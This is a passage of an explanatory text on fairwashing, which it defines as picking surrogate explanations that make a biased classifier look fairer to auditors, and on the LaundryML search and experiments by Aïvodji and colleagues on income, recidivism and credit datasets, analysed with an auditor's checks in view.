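Some shortfalls, which they call involuntary, result from imperfect fidelity. They describe deliberate fairwashing as a different optimisation problem, in which the company sets a ceiling below the model's own gap and looks for the most faithful surrogate whose gap stays under it.

The two problems can have the same solution. Suppose the rules for the promise-breaking classifier may use only harm and group membership. An honest developer who looks for the shortest list with a fidelity of at least 90% finds list A, and so does a dishonest one who looks for the most faithful list with a gap of at most 0.10. An auditor can't tell from the list which developer she is dealing with.

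A developer could count as a fairwasher because of the effect on the auditor, the developer's intention, or how the developer chose the surrogate. These criteria give the same answer for the dishonest developer but different answers in less obvious cases.

| Case | Misleads the auditor? | Intends to mislead? | Chooses the list for its looks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer picks A to hide the gap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
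| Developer wants the shortest list, which happens to be A | Yes | No | No |
| Developer sincerely believes C | Yes, about the reason | No | Depends |
| Developer tosses a coin between A and B and gets A | Yes | No | No |
| Auditor picks A because it is a tidy principle | Yes, herself | No | Yes |

If an explanation hides the grounds on which a person could have contested an unfavourable decision, it makes no difference to her whether anybody meant it to. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment in which explanations misled people although nobody intended this. Participants watched videos of three robots that behaved identically but explained their actions differently. One robot displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each available action was. Nobody could learn from these numbers why one action was better than another. Yet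 people with a background in AI rated this robot as more intelligent, although they found it the hardest to understand, because they associated mathematics with logical thinking. People without that background took its incomprehensibility as a sign of intelligence.

Ehsan and Riedl had shown the numbers in good faith and hadn't expected this. They distinguish such pitfalls from "dark patterns", designs meant to trick people, but warn against treating the lack of intent as an excuse. A bad actor who knows about a pitfall can also use it to trick people deliberately.

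Defining fairwashing by its effect, though, is too broad. Almost any imperfect surrogate of an unfair model misstates the gap, so almost every developer who submits one would be a fairwasher. Whether a developer counted as a fairwasher would also depend on the auditor's competence. An auditor who has the model's decisions and the group labels can calculate the model's gap directly, so list A's gap of zero won't mislead her. The same list would deceive a less careful auditor.

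Defining fairwashing by intent is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. By this standard, neither the developer who wanted the shortest list nor the one who tossed a coin is fairwashing, which seems right.

The sincere believer is harder to judge. He isn't lying when he reads list C, thinks it plausible that the classifier treats informal promises as less binding, and tells the auditor so. But he could easily rerun the classifier on the 60 disputed cases with the outsiders changed to insiders, and he would see every verdict flip. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* also discusses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, which involves indifference to whether one's statements are true. A developer who skips an easy check because he likes the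 answer he already has comes close to that. If fairwashing required an intention to deceive, companies would have a good reason not to check whether their explanations are true.

If we judge fairwashing by intent, we can also condemn a good surrogate. Suppose a developer plans to hunt for a flattering list, but the standard search returns list A on the first attempt and he submits it. Despite his bad intentions, the auditor receives exactly what an honest colleague would have sent. Intentions are also hard to prove, particularly in a company where one team fits the surrogates and another decides which ones the auditor sees.

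Hinns and colleagues offer a procedural criterion for counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have changed the decision, but it can be adapted to rule lists. Whoever gives the explanation first fixes a way of ranking the candidate explanations, including a rule for breaking ties. An explanation is *cherry-picked* if it isn't the top-ranked one. Ties alone don't imply cherry-picking, though frequent ties suggest that the ranking is too coarse to be trusted.

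This clears the developer who wanted the shortest list, provided he settled on that aim before he saw the candidates. It can also clear the developer who tossed a coin, but only if the number of tosses was fixed in advance. Lists A and B both have a fidelity of 94%, so they tie if ranked by fidelity alone. Depending on the toss, the auditor then sees a gap of either 0 or 0.60. The average of the two happens to be 0.30, the classifier's real gap, but the auditor sees only one list. A developer who may toss again whenever he dislikes the result can truthfully say that a coin decided, even though he has a 97% chance of getting A within five tosses.

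The timing matters because a reasonable ranking can almost always be found afterwards. In an example by Hinns and colleagues, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. She would have got the loan if she were a man earning €28,000, or if she earned €26,000, had a permanent job and were a year older. If the best explanation is the one that changes the fewest features, the lender has to give the first, which mentions gender. If it is the one closest to her actual situation after scaling the features, the second is better, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044 for the first. Both measures are standard. A lender who looks at the candidates before choosing the measure can leave gender out and still present the explanation as the best one, which Hinns and colleagues call "omittance". Someone who fits rule lists can make similar choices, for instance whether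 to penalise rules or conditions, and which features the rules may mention.

Hinns and colleagues assume that the ranking is sound. This assumption matters greatly for fairwashing. Suppose a developer decides in advance to submit the list with the smallest gap among those with at least 90% fidelity. List A ranks first, so he hasn't cherry-picked, but his ranking is designed to produce flattering explanations. (The search algorithm that Aïvodji and colleagues built to demonstrate fairwashing also rewards a small gap.) The auditor can discount the result if he tells her about the ranking. But if he lets her think that he ranked the lists by fidelity and length, he deceives her even though he followed his procedure.

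This can happen without a dishonest developer, as in the case of the auditor who likes tidy principles. She fits the surrogates herself and must choose between A and B. Surrogate A, "a breach is permissible if it averts serious harm", sounds like something a decent person might believe, while B sounds like prejudice. She could defend A as one condition shorter, but if she picks it because it sounds decent, she is assuming the answer to the question the audit was supposed to settle. This mistake is easy to make with a classifier built solely to make moral judgements.

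A *fairwashed surrogate* can therefore be defined as one that somebody chooses from the Rashomon set because it looks fairer or more principled than the model it explains. One test is whether they would have made the same choice if the flattering content had been in a rival list. The developer who wanted the shortest list would still have picked the shortest, and a single coin toss would have given the same result. The tidy-minded auditor would have switched. For the sincere believer, it depends on where his belief came from. If he knows that the people who labelled the training data had instructions to go easier on informal promises, he has a reason to favour C besides how it looks. If C only struck him as what a good classifier would do, he has fairwashed the model to himself as well as to the auditor.

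Intent then matters for blame and punishment, since the auditor in the example deceived only herself. But a surrogate chosen in good faith that hides a gap of 0.30 does as much damage as a fairwashed one, and correcting it is just as urgent.

### Related practices

Writers also use "fairwashing" for practices that don't involve choosing among surrogates. One is to alter the model so that explanation methods produce misleading explanations of it. Hinns and colleagues note that researchers have built models that are biased on real data but appear unbiased under common local explanation methods. A developer who fairwashes by choosing a surrogate leaves the model unchanged.

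*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, uses "fairwashing" to mean that a company lets auditors query a different model from the one it applies to customers. The auditor then has false data, while an auditor who receives list A has the classifier's real verdicts and a misleading account of them. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues treat unfairness and concealment as separate findings because they call for different legal responses, and the distinction is just as useful for surrogates.

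Picking a counterfactual for one person that makes the company look good is closer to choosing a surrogate, because the company selects among explanations of an unchanged model. The fictional lender Bob did this to Alice, and *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes an imaginary bank that does it to hide its preference for one demographic group. Such an explanation doesn't describe how the lender treats anyone else.

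Deploying the fairest of several equally accurate models is legitimate because that model then makes the decisions, even though finding it can involve the same kind of search through a Rashomon set. If the owner of the promise-breaking classifier replaced it with list A, breaches against insiders and outsiders in the audit set really would get permission at the same rate.

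## Searching for a rule list that shows a smaller group gap

For their 2019 paper, Aïvodji and colleagues also wrote a program, LaundryML, to show that fairwashing was a practical risk. It needs only a set of cases and the model's decisions on them. It returns dozens of rule lists that imitate the model while showing a small group gap. A dishonest company can then pick the most convenient one, either by applying another criterion or by reading through them.

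### Scoring the lists

LaundryML is a modified version of the CORELS algorithm. The main change is to the score that the search tries to minimise:

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{misclassification} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Here, misclassification is 1 − fidelity, unfairness is the list's own group gap, and $K$ is again the number of rules. The score does not include the model's gap, so the search pushes the list's gap towards zero however large the model's gap is.

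The weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the search penalizes the group gap relative to disagreement. At $\beta = 0$ the search ignores the gap and optimizes only for fidelity and brevity. At $\beta = 0.5$ a percentage point of gap counts as much as a percentage point of disagreement. At $\beta = 0.9$ it counts nine times as much, so the search can add up to nine points of disagreement to remove one point of gap.

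The weight $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule, as in CORELS, but its effect now depends on $\beta$. Disagreement counts for only a tenth as much at $\beta = 0.9$ as at $\beta = 0$. With $\lambda = 0.005$, a rule that leaves the gap unchanged has to remove disagreement on 5% of the cases to offset its penalty, instead of 0.5%. Raising $\beta$ therefore also tends to make the lists shorter and cruder.

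The promise-breaking example shows how the best-scoring list changes. The table gives the scores at $\lambda = 0.005$ for the example's three lists and for a trivial list that has no rules and forbids every breach.

| List | Disagreement | Gap | Rules | Score, β = 0 | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 0.2 | Score, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harm) | 0.06 | 0 | 1 | 0.065 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.011 |
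| B (harm or outsider) | 0.06 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.070 | 0.124 | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| C (harm or informal) | 0 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.280 |
| Forbid everything | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0.460 | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.046 |

List C, which matches the classifier perfectly, has the best score until $\beta$ reaches about 0.15. Above that, list A scores best because it shows no gap. At $\beta = 0.9$ the trivial list comes second, although it disagrees with the classifier on nearly half of the cases, and at $\beta = 0.99$ it would come first.

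### Getting fifty lists instead of one

CORELS stops when it has found the best list. To find more lists, LaundryML uses a method that Hara and Ishihata published in 2018. If the best list contains three conditions, for example, the program records that list and runs three new searches, each excluding a different condition from that list. It puts the resulting lists in a queue, takes out the one with the best score, records it if it is new, and excludes its conditions one at a time in the same way.

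If the best list mentions sex, for example, one of the new searches excludes that feature. That search may find a list that is almost as faithful and names only acceptable features. This can happen even at $\beta = 0$, so a company could score the lists honestly and still mislead people by picking a flattering one.

### The test on income and recidivism data

Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on two datasets common in fairness research. The first, Adult Income, comes from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The second is the ProPublica data on reoffending in Florida.

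They split each dataset into three parts. They used the first to train the black-box model, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They used the second, the audit set, to collect the forest's predictions and fit the rule lists, and the third to check the forest's accuracy and group gap on other cases.

The experiments tested group complaints and individual complaints separately. For the group complaint, LaundryML ran with two values of $\lambda$ (0.005 and 0.01) and six of $\beta$ (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), making twelve settings per dataset, and produced 50 lists for each setting. The list chosen was the most faithful one whose gap was at most half the forest's.

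| | Adult Income | ProPublica recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 32,561 | 6,167 |
| Feature that defines the groups | Gender | Race |
| Conditions available for rules | 28 | 27 |
| Forest's accuracy, audit set | 84.3% | 65.9% |
| Forest's gap, audit set | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Forest's gap, test set | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Chosen list's gap, audit set | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Chosen list's fidelity, audit set | 0.908 | 0.748 |

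An auditor who saw only the chosen lists would think each forest's group gap was less than half its actual size. The search needed only a desktop processor with 16 GB of memory. The public code, *LaundryML*, includes scripts that select the best list for each dataset.

The forests' own gaps also varied from one part of the data to another, by 0.05 on Adult and 0.04 on the recidivism data. The chosen Adult list understated the gap by 0.072, not much more than that variation. Aïvodji and colleagues report one split of each dataset here, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the general result.

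### What the chosen lists look like

Aïvodji and colleagues print both lists. The one for the recidivism data reads roughly as follows, where "yes" again means that the person will reoffend:

```
if       priors are 16–27                then predict yes
else if  priors are 9–14                 then predict yes
else if  age is over 45                  then predict no
else if  any other juvenile offences     then predict yes
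else                                     predict no
```

"Other" juvenile offences are those that are neither felonies nor misdemeanours. The list doesn't include race, and most of it sounds like common sense. Oddly, though, a 40-year-old with ten priors gets a "yes", while one with thirty priors and no juvenile record gets a "no", because thirty is outside both ranges. An attentive auditor might well question this, so a company that read through the candidates before choosing might prefer a tidier list with slightly lower fidelity.

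The Adult list has five conditions: capital gains above $7,056, being single, having a high-school education, and two categories of occupation. None of them is gender, but the list still has a gap of 0.058, which is possible only if some of the conditions are more common in one gender than in the other.

Aïvodji and colleagues also examined the forests and the chosen lists with FairML, a tool that queries a model to estimate how much each feature contributes to its predictions. On Adult, gender was the second most important feature for the forest and the least important for the list. On the recidivism data, race ranked fifth for the forest and thirteenth for the list.

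These rankings add little to what a reader can see in the lists. If a list doesn't use gender, changing someone's recorded gender can't change its prediction, so gender should rank low. The rankings are more useful as a warning about auditing with FairML. An auditor who ran it on the surrogate would find nothing wrong, and would need query access to the forest to run it there and find that gender ranks second.

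### Is 0.748 faithful enough?

The chosen recidivism list disagrees with the forest on a quarter of the people in the audit set, so it would be hard to present it as a faithful account of how the forest decides. About 45% of the people in ProPublica's data reoffended. If the forest predicts "yes" about that often, a trivial surrogate that predicts "no" for everyone would have a fidelity of about 0.55 and a gap of zero. The list's fidelity of 0.75 would then be less than halfway from the trivial surrogate's to a perfect 1.

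The same caution applies to Adult, because about three quarters of the people in it earn less than $50,000. If a forest predicted high incomes for one person in five, a rule that predicted a low income for everyone would agree with it on 80% of cases. A fidelity of 0.908 would beat that rule by only about 11 percentage points.

Aïvodji and colleagues plot fidelity against the group gap for every value of $\beta$. Both fall as $\beta$ rises, so the lists chosen for a smaller gap were generally less faithful than those from the honest searches at $\beta = 0$. Lists were more faithful when a lower $\lambda$ allowed them more rules.

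Whether the chosen list belongs to the Rashomon set depends on the size of this loss. Suppose the best honest list for the recidivism data had a fidelity of 0.76. It would disagree with the forest on 24% of cases and the chosen list on 25.2%, so a tolerance of $\tau = 0.05$ would admit the chosen list. If the best honest list instead had a fidelity of 0.80, the tolerance would have to be at least 0.26, and few people would call the two lists equally faithful.

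Hinns and colleagues write that surrogates of comparable fidelity often differ in fairness, and the Adult result supports this better than the recidivism result does. But the low fidelity on the recidivism data may be partly due to the use of short rule lists. In the 2021 follow-up by Aïvodji and colleagues, logistic regressions (which add up weighted features) kept a fidelity above 81% on that data with less than half the black-box model's group gap. Their fidelity was only slightly lower than that of logistic regressions trained without a fairness constraint.

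### How much did the search itself hide?

Honest surrogates understate gaps too, so the chosen lists should also be compared with honest surrogates of the same fidelity. The earlier formula allows a rough comparison, since a surrogate with true-positive rate $T$ and false-positive rate $F$ in both groups shows $(T-F)$ times the forest's gap.

Suppose a surrogate for the recidivism data has a fidelity of 0.748 and makes errors at the same rate for both verdicts and both groups. Then $T = 0.748$ and $F = 0.252$, and the surrogate would show a gap of

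$$(0.748 - 0.252) \times 0.17 \approx 0.084$$

The list that Aïvodji and colleagues chose shows a gap of 0.080. An ordinary surrogate with equally low fidelity could therefore have shown nearly the same gap without anyone searching for a smaller one. The company would still mislead the auditor if it had a more faithful list and withheld it. But it would be hiding the gap mostly through the list's low fidelity, and an auditor who required higher fidelity would reject the list.

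On Adult, the same calculation gives $(0.908 - 0.092) \times 0.13 \approx 0.106$, well above the chosen list's gap of 0.058. Equal error rates are less plausible there, since a short list probably misses more high earners than it adds. In the most extreme case, all its errors are missed high earners. If the forest predicts a high income for one person in five, the list would then miss 46% of those people, and its gap would be $0.54 \times 0.13 \approx 0.070$.

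Even this is more than 0.058, so the Adult list probably hides more of the gap than crude imitation alone would. But these comparisons depend on assumed error rates, and the margin in the last one is small. The experiment shows that a search can easily find a list that makes the model look fairer than it is, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the gap one can hide by choosing among equally faithful lists.

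The reported fidelity would not have protected the auditor either. By the limit derived earlier, a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.908 can understate a gap by at least 0.18 whatever the group sizes, and the Adult forest's whole gap was only 0.13. At a fidelity of 0.748, the limit is at least 0.50, about three times the recidivism forest's gap.

### Explaining one refusal at a time

For individual complaints, LaundryML fits its lists to the cases most similar to the complainant's. Aïvodji and colleagues used the nearest tenth of the audit set and left the effect of that choice to later work. They looked at women who received the unfavourable prediction from the Adult forest and Black people who received it from the recidivism forest. They included only people whose nearest tenth had a gap above 0.05, which left 2,634 women and 285 Black people.

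For each person, they ran LaundryML with $\lambda = 0.005$ and five values of $\beta$, producing 50 lists for each value. They discarded the lists whose prediction for that person differed from the forest's, then kept the remaining list with the smallest group gap among the person's neighbours. The table gives the share of people for whom at least one list matched the forest's prediction.

| β | Adult Income | ProPublica recidivism |
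|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.90% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 94.95% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 97.72% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 99.16% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% |

At $\beta = 0.9$, each of the 2,634 women could have received an explanation that matched the model's decision about her and showed no gap. On the recidivism data, every person could have received one whose gap was at most half the forest's. In the paper's chart, those gaps range from about 0.05 to 0.09.

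These results look stronger than those for the whole audit set, but the test is much easier because an explanation only has to match the model's verdict for one person. A rule list that refuses everyone passes for anyone the model refused, and its gap is always zero. Only the penalty for disagreeing with the model about that person's neighbours keeps LaundryML from returning this list, and that penalty is small when $\beta$ is high.

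Suppose a refused woman has 1,000 neighbours, half of them women, and the model approves 100 of the men and 50 of the women. The local gap is 0.10. "Refuse everyone" disagrees with the model on 15% of the neighbours and has no rules, so at $\beta = 0.9$ it scores $0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.015$. A three-rule list that reproduces every decision scores far worse, at $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.015 = 0.105$, where the 0.015 is the penalty for its three rules. At $\beta = 0.1$ the order reverses, and "Refuse everyone" scores 0.135 while the three-rule list scores 0.025.

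This may explain why agreement on Adult rises with $\beta$, even though a higher $\beta$ puts less weight on fidelity. At $\beta = 0.1$, all 50 lists disagreed with the forest for about 187 of the women, predicting a high income for them. A larger penalty on the gap favours lists that treat everyone in the neighbourhood alike. Where most neighbours have the unfavourable verdict, such a list will usually give it to the complainant too.

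The local attack remains a concern despite these objections. A woman who receives a single explanation can confirm only that it gives her own verdict, because she has no list of neighbours on which to test it. The company also doesn't have to make its explanations consistent with one another. Two women with similar records could receive different rules for the same refusal, and they would find out only if they compared their explanations. The company loses this freedom when the whole group complains, because one rule list has to serve for everybody.

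An auditor could make the attack much harder by also requiring a minimum fidelity among the neighbours. The rule "refuse everyone" would then fail wherever the model approves a substantial share of the neighbours. The experiment does not show how many of the 2,634 women could still have received an explanation without a gap under that requirement.

### Other models and fairness measures

In the appendices, Aïvodji and colleagues repeat the group experiment with fairness measures other than the demographic parity gap and with three other kinds of black-box model: a support vector machine (which separates the two verdicts with a boundary), XGBoost (which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it) and a neural network. LaundryML works on all three without modification because it uses only their verdicts.

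For each model, they plot the fidelity of the rule lists whose gap is smaller than the model's own. This is a weaker requirement than the main experiment's, which was half the gap, and many honest surrogates would meet it. All of these checks also use Adult, the dataset with the stronger main result. They make it unlikely that the Adult result depends on some peculiarity of random forests, but they don't address the low fidelity on the recidivism data.

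In preliminary runs, Aïvodji and colleagues found slightly lower fidelity on the test set than on the audit set. They suggested that a rule list made for one group of complainants might explain the decisions less well if more people joined the complaint.

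## How far a fairwashed surrogate holds on new cases and new models

In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues tested whether an auditor could expose a surrogate tailored to one group of complainants by checking it on other people or after the company had updated its model. They concluded that neither check would reliably catch a fairwashed surrogate. Their 2019 work had given some reason to think such checks might succeed, because the surrogates' fidelity was slightly lower on test data.

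### The design of the experiments

They used four datasets.

| Dataset | People | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Women and men |
| Bank Marketing | 41,175 | Whether a Portuguese bank's customer will open a term deposit | Ages 30–60 and everyone else |
| COMPAS | 6,150 | Reoffending within two years | African-American and Caucasian people |
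| Default Credit | 29,986 | Whether a Taiwanese credit-card user will default | Women and men |

They trained the black-box models on 67% of each dataset, used 16.5% as the audit set and kept the last 16.5% as fresh cases. The black-box models were a neural network, a random forest, and XGBoost and AdaBoost, which both combine many small models trained one after another. The surrogates were logistic regressions, decision trees and rule lists, and the fairness measures were demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds. They repeated everything on ten random splits and averaged the results.

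LaundryML had given the group gap a weight in its score. The new search sets a ceiling on it instead:

$$\text{minimise } L(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{gap}(c) \le \epsilon$$

Here $L(c)$ is the surrogate's average loss against the model's verdicts on the audit set. For each combination of model, measure and type of surrogate, they ran the search with 300 values of $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. Each run yields one surrogate, with a fidelity and a gap. They then dropped every surrogate for which another was at least as faithful and at least as fair, and better on one of the two. The rest form the trade-off curve, which gives the highest fidelity the search found at each level of unfairness.

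In the promise-breaking example, list B (fidelity 94%, gap 0.60) is not on the curve because list A has the same fidelity and no gap. "Forbid everything" is not on it either, because A is more faithful and just as fair. That leaves A (94%, gap 0) and C (100%, gap 0.30), and a developer who sets a ceiling of 0.10 on the gap gets A.

### Fidelity on the audit set

The main results are for logistic regressions that were at least 50% less unfair than the model. Their fidelity stayed above 92% on Adult, 96% on Marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on Default Credit for every model and fairness measure Aïvodji and colleagues used. Their chart appears to show that demographic parity produced the lowest figure for each dataset. The table gives the demographic parity results for three of the models (AdaBoost, the neural network and the random forest).

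| Dataset | Model's group gap | Surrogate's fidelity, gap at least halved | Loss against an unconstrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.16–0.17 | 93–94% | About 2% |
| Bank Marketing | 0.09–0.10 | 96–97% | Under 1% |
| COMPAS | 0.24–0.28 | 81–84% | 11–13% |
| Default Credit | 0.03 | 91–94% | 2–3% |

The paper calls the loss of fidelity small, which is true on three datasets but not on COMPAS. There, an unconstrained logistic regression matches the model on about 94% of cases, and a company that halves the group gap loses more than a tenth of that fidelity.

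The rough calculation used for the 2019 lists gives a gap of about 0.15 to 0.19 for unconstrained COMPAS surrogates with these fidelities. The constrained surrogates had to stay below 0.12 to 0.14, so the constraint hides a little more of the gap than the same low fidelity alone would.

These surrogates may also be hard to read. After encoding, a logistic regression has 40 features for Adult and 61 for Marketing. Aïvodji and colleagues trained the regressions and trees with exponentiated gradient reduction. According to the documentation of AIF360, a toolkit of fairness algorithms, this method returns a randomized classifier, which picks one of several models at random for each case. Unless the researchers reduced the classifier to a single model, their "logistic regression" may be several regressions, each with its own probability of being picked. An auditor would find that much harder to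 read than a rule list.

The rule lists avoid this problem. They came from FairCORELS, a version of CORELS that accepts a limit on unfairness. But *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) found FairCORELS less accurate on Adult and COMPAS than its developers had reported. That comparison measured accuracy against real outcomes rather than a model's predictions, but it is still a reason not to assume that short rule lists would do as well as the regressions.

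### Three of the measures reward accurate copying

Equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds all compare each verdict with a right answer. For the black-box models, the right answer was what people actually did. For the surrogates, the paper's formula uses the black-box model's verdicts instead. The results fit this reading, because the same surrogate on the same audit set has a different equalized-odds gap depending on which model the researchers compare it with. If they had used real outcomes, the gap would be the same whichever model they chose.

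When the model's verdicts are taken as the right answers, a perfect copy of any model scores zero on all three measures because it makes no errors in either group. The copy would therefore count as completely fair even if the model rejected far more creditworthy women than creditworthy men.

On COMPAS, the regressions kept a fidelity of about 93–94% under all three measures, losing at most 0.2% compared with unconstrained regressions. The ceiling probably reduced fidelity so little because an ordinary faithful surrogate already met it, or nearly did.

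Such a surrogate also can't hide much of the gap between groups. To satisfy equalized odds, measured this way, it must make errors at the same rate in each group, and those errors shrink the gap only as much as an honest surrogate's would. So only the demographic parity results are good evidence of how much a company can hide.

### Comparison with a surrogate that ignores the applicant

A constant surrogate, such as "refuse everyone", gives every applicant the model's more common decision. Its gap between groups is zero, so a company can use it however low the ceiling on the gap is. The trade-off curve therefore never falls below this surrogate's fidelity.

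Its exact fidelity depends on how often each model gives each verdict, which Aïvodji and colleagues don't report, but the frequency of the real outcomes gives a rough estimate. *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (2022) reports that the rarer outcome makes up 24% of cases in Adult, 11% in Marketing and 46% in COMPAS. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that about 22% of the people in Default Credit defaulted.

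The models' accuracy limits how far their predictions can depart from these frequencies. If a share $r$ of people have the rarer outcome and the model is wrong about a share $e$ of people, it predicts that outcome for a share between $r - e$ and $r + e$, even if all its errors go in the same direction. On Adult, $r = 0.24$ and $e = 0.15$, so the model predicts a high income for between 9% and 39% of people, and the surrogate "nobody earns over $50,000" has a fidelity between 61% and 91%.

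| Dataset | Constant surrogate, estimated fidelity | Possible range | Fairwashed regression, lowest fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 76% | 61–91% | 93% |
| Bank Marketing | 89% | 80–98% | 96% |
| COMPAS | 54% | 50–87% | 81% |
| Default Credit | 78% | 58–98% | 91% |

By the estimates in the second column, the fairwashed regressions close between 58% (Default Credit) and 71% (Adult) of the gap between the constant surrogate and a perfect match. COMPAS, which looked much worse than the others, closes 59%, and Marketing, which looked best, closes 66%. Most of the difference between COMPAS's 81% and Marketing's 96% therefore reflects how rare the less common verdict is in each dataset.

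The estimates may also make the regressions look better than they are, because a model trained for accuracy often predicts a rare outcome less often than it happens. If the Default Credit model predicted default for one person in eight, the constant surrogate would have a fidelity of 87.5%. A regression with a fidelity of 91% would then close only about a quarter of the gap between the constant surrogate and a perfect match.

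Positive predictions are also rare on Marketing, which makes a gap easy to hide. Suppose the model predicts that 6% of customers will open a deposit, and a surrogate misses half of these customers in each age group but makes no other errors. Its fidelity is 97% and its gap between age groups is half the model's. The surrogate therefore does about as well as the regressions in the experiment, even though it doesn't target either group.

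An ordinary fitting procedure can even produce a constant model by itself. In the dataset survey, a plain logistic regression trained on Default Credit with no fairness constraint predicted "no default" for everyone, with 78.2% accuracy and a group gap of zero. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* reports 77.9% accuracy for three of five classifiers on the same data, which is suspiciously close to the share of people who didn't default.

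Default Credit is a poor test of fairwashing because its models had little unfairness to hide. The gaps were between 0.01 and 0.04 across all four models and all four measures. Halving a gap of 0.03 makes a model look fairer by 1.5 percentage points, and many auditors would have passed the model as it was. Adult and COMPAS, with gaps of 0.16 or more, are more informative.

### New cases

Aïvodji and colleagues took the surrogates fitted to the audit set and recomputed their fidelity and unfairness on a second group of people, to see whether this would expose the fairwashing. They found trade-off curves similar to those for the audit set and concluded that an auditor with a second, secret audit set would catch only the minority of surrogates whose fidelity drops considerably.

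This is expected, because the audit set and the fresh cases are random samples from the same source, and a logistic regression with a few dozen weights has little room to memorize thousands of people. Fairwashing here means training a model under a fairness constraint, with the black-box model's predictions as labels. So whether it holds on new cases is the ordinary question of whether fairness in training carries over to test data.

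A fairwashed surrogate's apparent fairness doesn't carry over perfectly to new cases. *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* (2023) compares fairness on training and test data, including the Adult dataset, and proposes a way of reweighting cases that brings the two fairness levels closer together. Aïvodji and colleagues had already warned that dishonest companies could use such techniques to make their surrogates more stable.

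Chance also limits what a second audit set can reveal. The COMPAS audit set contains about 1,000 people. If each group makes up half of it and the two verdicts are about equally common, the standard error of a measured gap is about 0.03. A surrogate that showed a gap of 0.12 on the first set could easily show 0.08 or 0.16 on the second, even if nobody had tailored it to the first. An Adult audit set has about 8,000 people and a standard error near 0.01, so chance would be unlikely to produce a change that large.

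However, people who complain are not a random sample of everyone the model has judged. The first complainants might come from one city or bank branch, and the next ones from somewhere else. Random splits don't test how well a surrogate handles such a change. An auditor is more likely to find disagreements if she includes combinations of features missing from the first set, such as the informal promises to insiders that would expose list C.

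### New models

Companies retrain their models often, so an explanation written for an old model might not fit the new one. To simulate an update, Aïvodji and colleagues treated each of the four black-box models in turn as the old version and the other three as possible new ones. They fitted a surrogate to the old model with a ceiling of 0.03, 0.05 or 0.1, then measured it against the new models on the same audit set.

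In the highlighted example, a logistic regression with 95% fidelity to the neural network on Adult had 94% fidelity to AdaBoost, 95% to the random forest and 93% to XGBoost. Its unfairness was capped at 0.05 as measured by predictive equality, one of the measures that reward accurate copying. With the same cap on demographic parity, fidelity to both the original and the new models was 90–92% on Adult and only about 73% on COMPAS.

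These results depend heavily on the similarity of the four models, which agreed with one another on 95–96% of Adult cases and 90–95% of COMPAS cases. If a surrogate disagrees with the old model on 5% of cases, and the old and new models disagree on 4%, the surrogate can disagree with the new model on at most 9%. Its fidelity to the new model must therefore be at least 91%, and the observed 93–95% is only slightly higher.

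The surrogate's demographic parity gap cannot change in this test because it depends only on the surrogate's predictions and the people in the audit set, and both stay the same. The other measures can change because they use the new model's predictions, and some surrogates exceeded the ceiling with a new model, more often on COMPAS than on Adult.

The experiment shows that a small update is unlikely to expose a fairwashed surrogate. But all four models were trained on the same data. If a company adds new features, collects data from a different period or corrects the bias, its new model could disagree with the old one far more often, and the results provide little evidence about whether the old explanation would still hold.

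### The range of gaps at a given fidelity

Since fidelity barely fell on new cases or new models, Aïvodji and colleagues looked for another way to measure how easily a company can fairwash a given model. They set a minimum fidelity and computed the range of gaps between groups among all surrogates that reach it. The method comes from *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), where Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova computed the range of disparities over all models that predict about equally well.

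In the notation used earlier, the lower end of the range is the solution of

$$\text{minimise } \text{gap}_{\pm}(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(c) \le v$$

where $\text{gap}_{\pm}$ keeps its sign, so that a surrogate may favour either group, and $v$ is the largest loss allowed. Maximising instead of minimising gives the upper end. If every surrogate in the range has a gap close to the model's own, fairwashing fails at that fidelity. If the range includes zero, a company can show a surrogate with no gap. In the promise-breaking example, the range at 94% fidelity stretches at least from list A's gap of 0 to list B's 0.60.

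For logistic surrogates of the neural network, the range was wider on Adult than on COMPAS. The researchers infer that fairwashing is easier on Adult, which fits the much smaller loss of fidelity there. They didn't compare the datasets at equal fidelity. The chart covers fidelities from 0.907 to 0.95 on Adult and 0.70 to 0.895 on COMPAS. Lower fidelity leaves more room for misleading surrogates, so this difference should have widened the COMPAS range. The COMPAS range was still narrower, which makes the finding more convincing.

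The range of gaps is more informative than a single fidelity figure, and a high enough minimum fidelity excludes constant surrogates. But honest developers may rarely reach the ends of the range, so an auditor also needs to know how the gaps are distributed within it to judge whether a submitted surrogate is unusual. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) estimates such distributions for COMPAS from random samples of near-optimal rule sets. It reports the range, median and quartiles of four fairness measures, and the estimates approach the values for the full Rashomon set as the samples grow.

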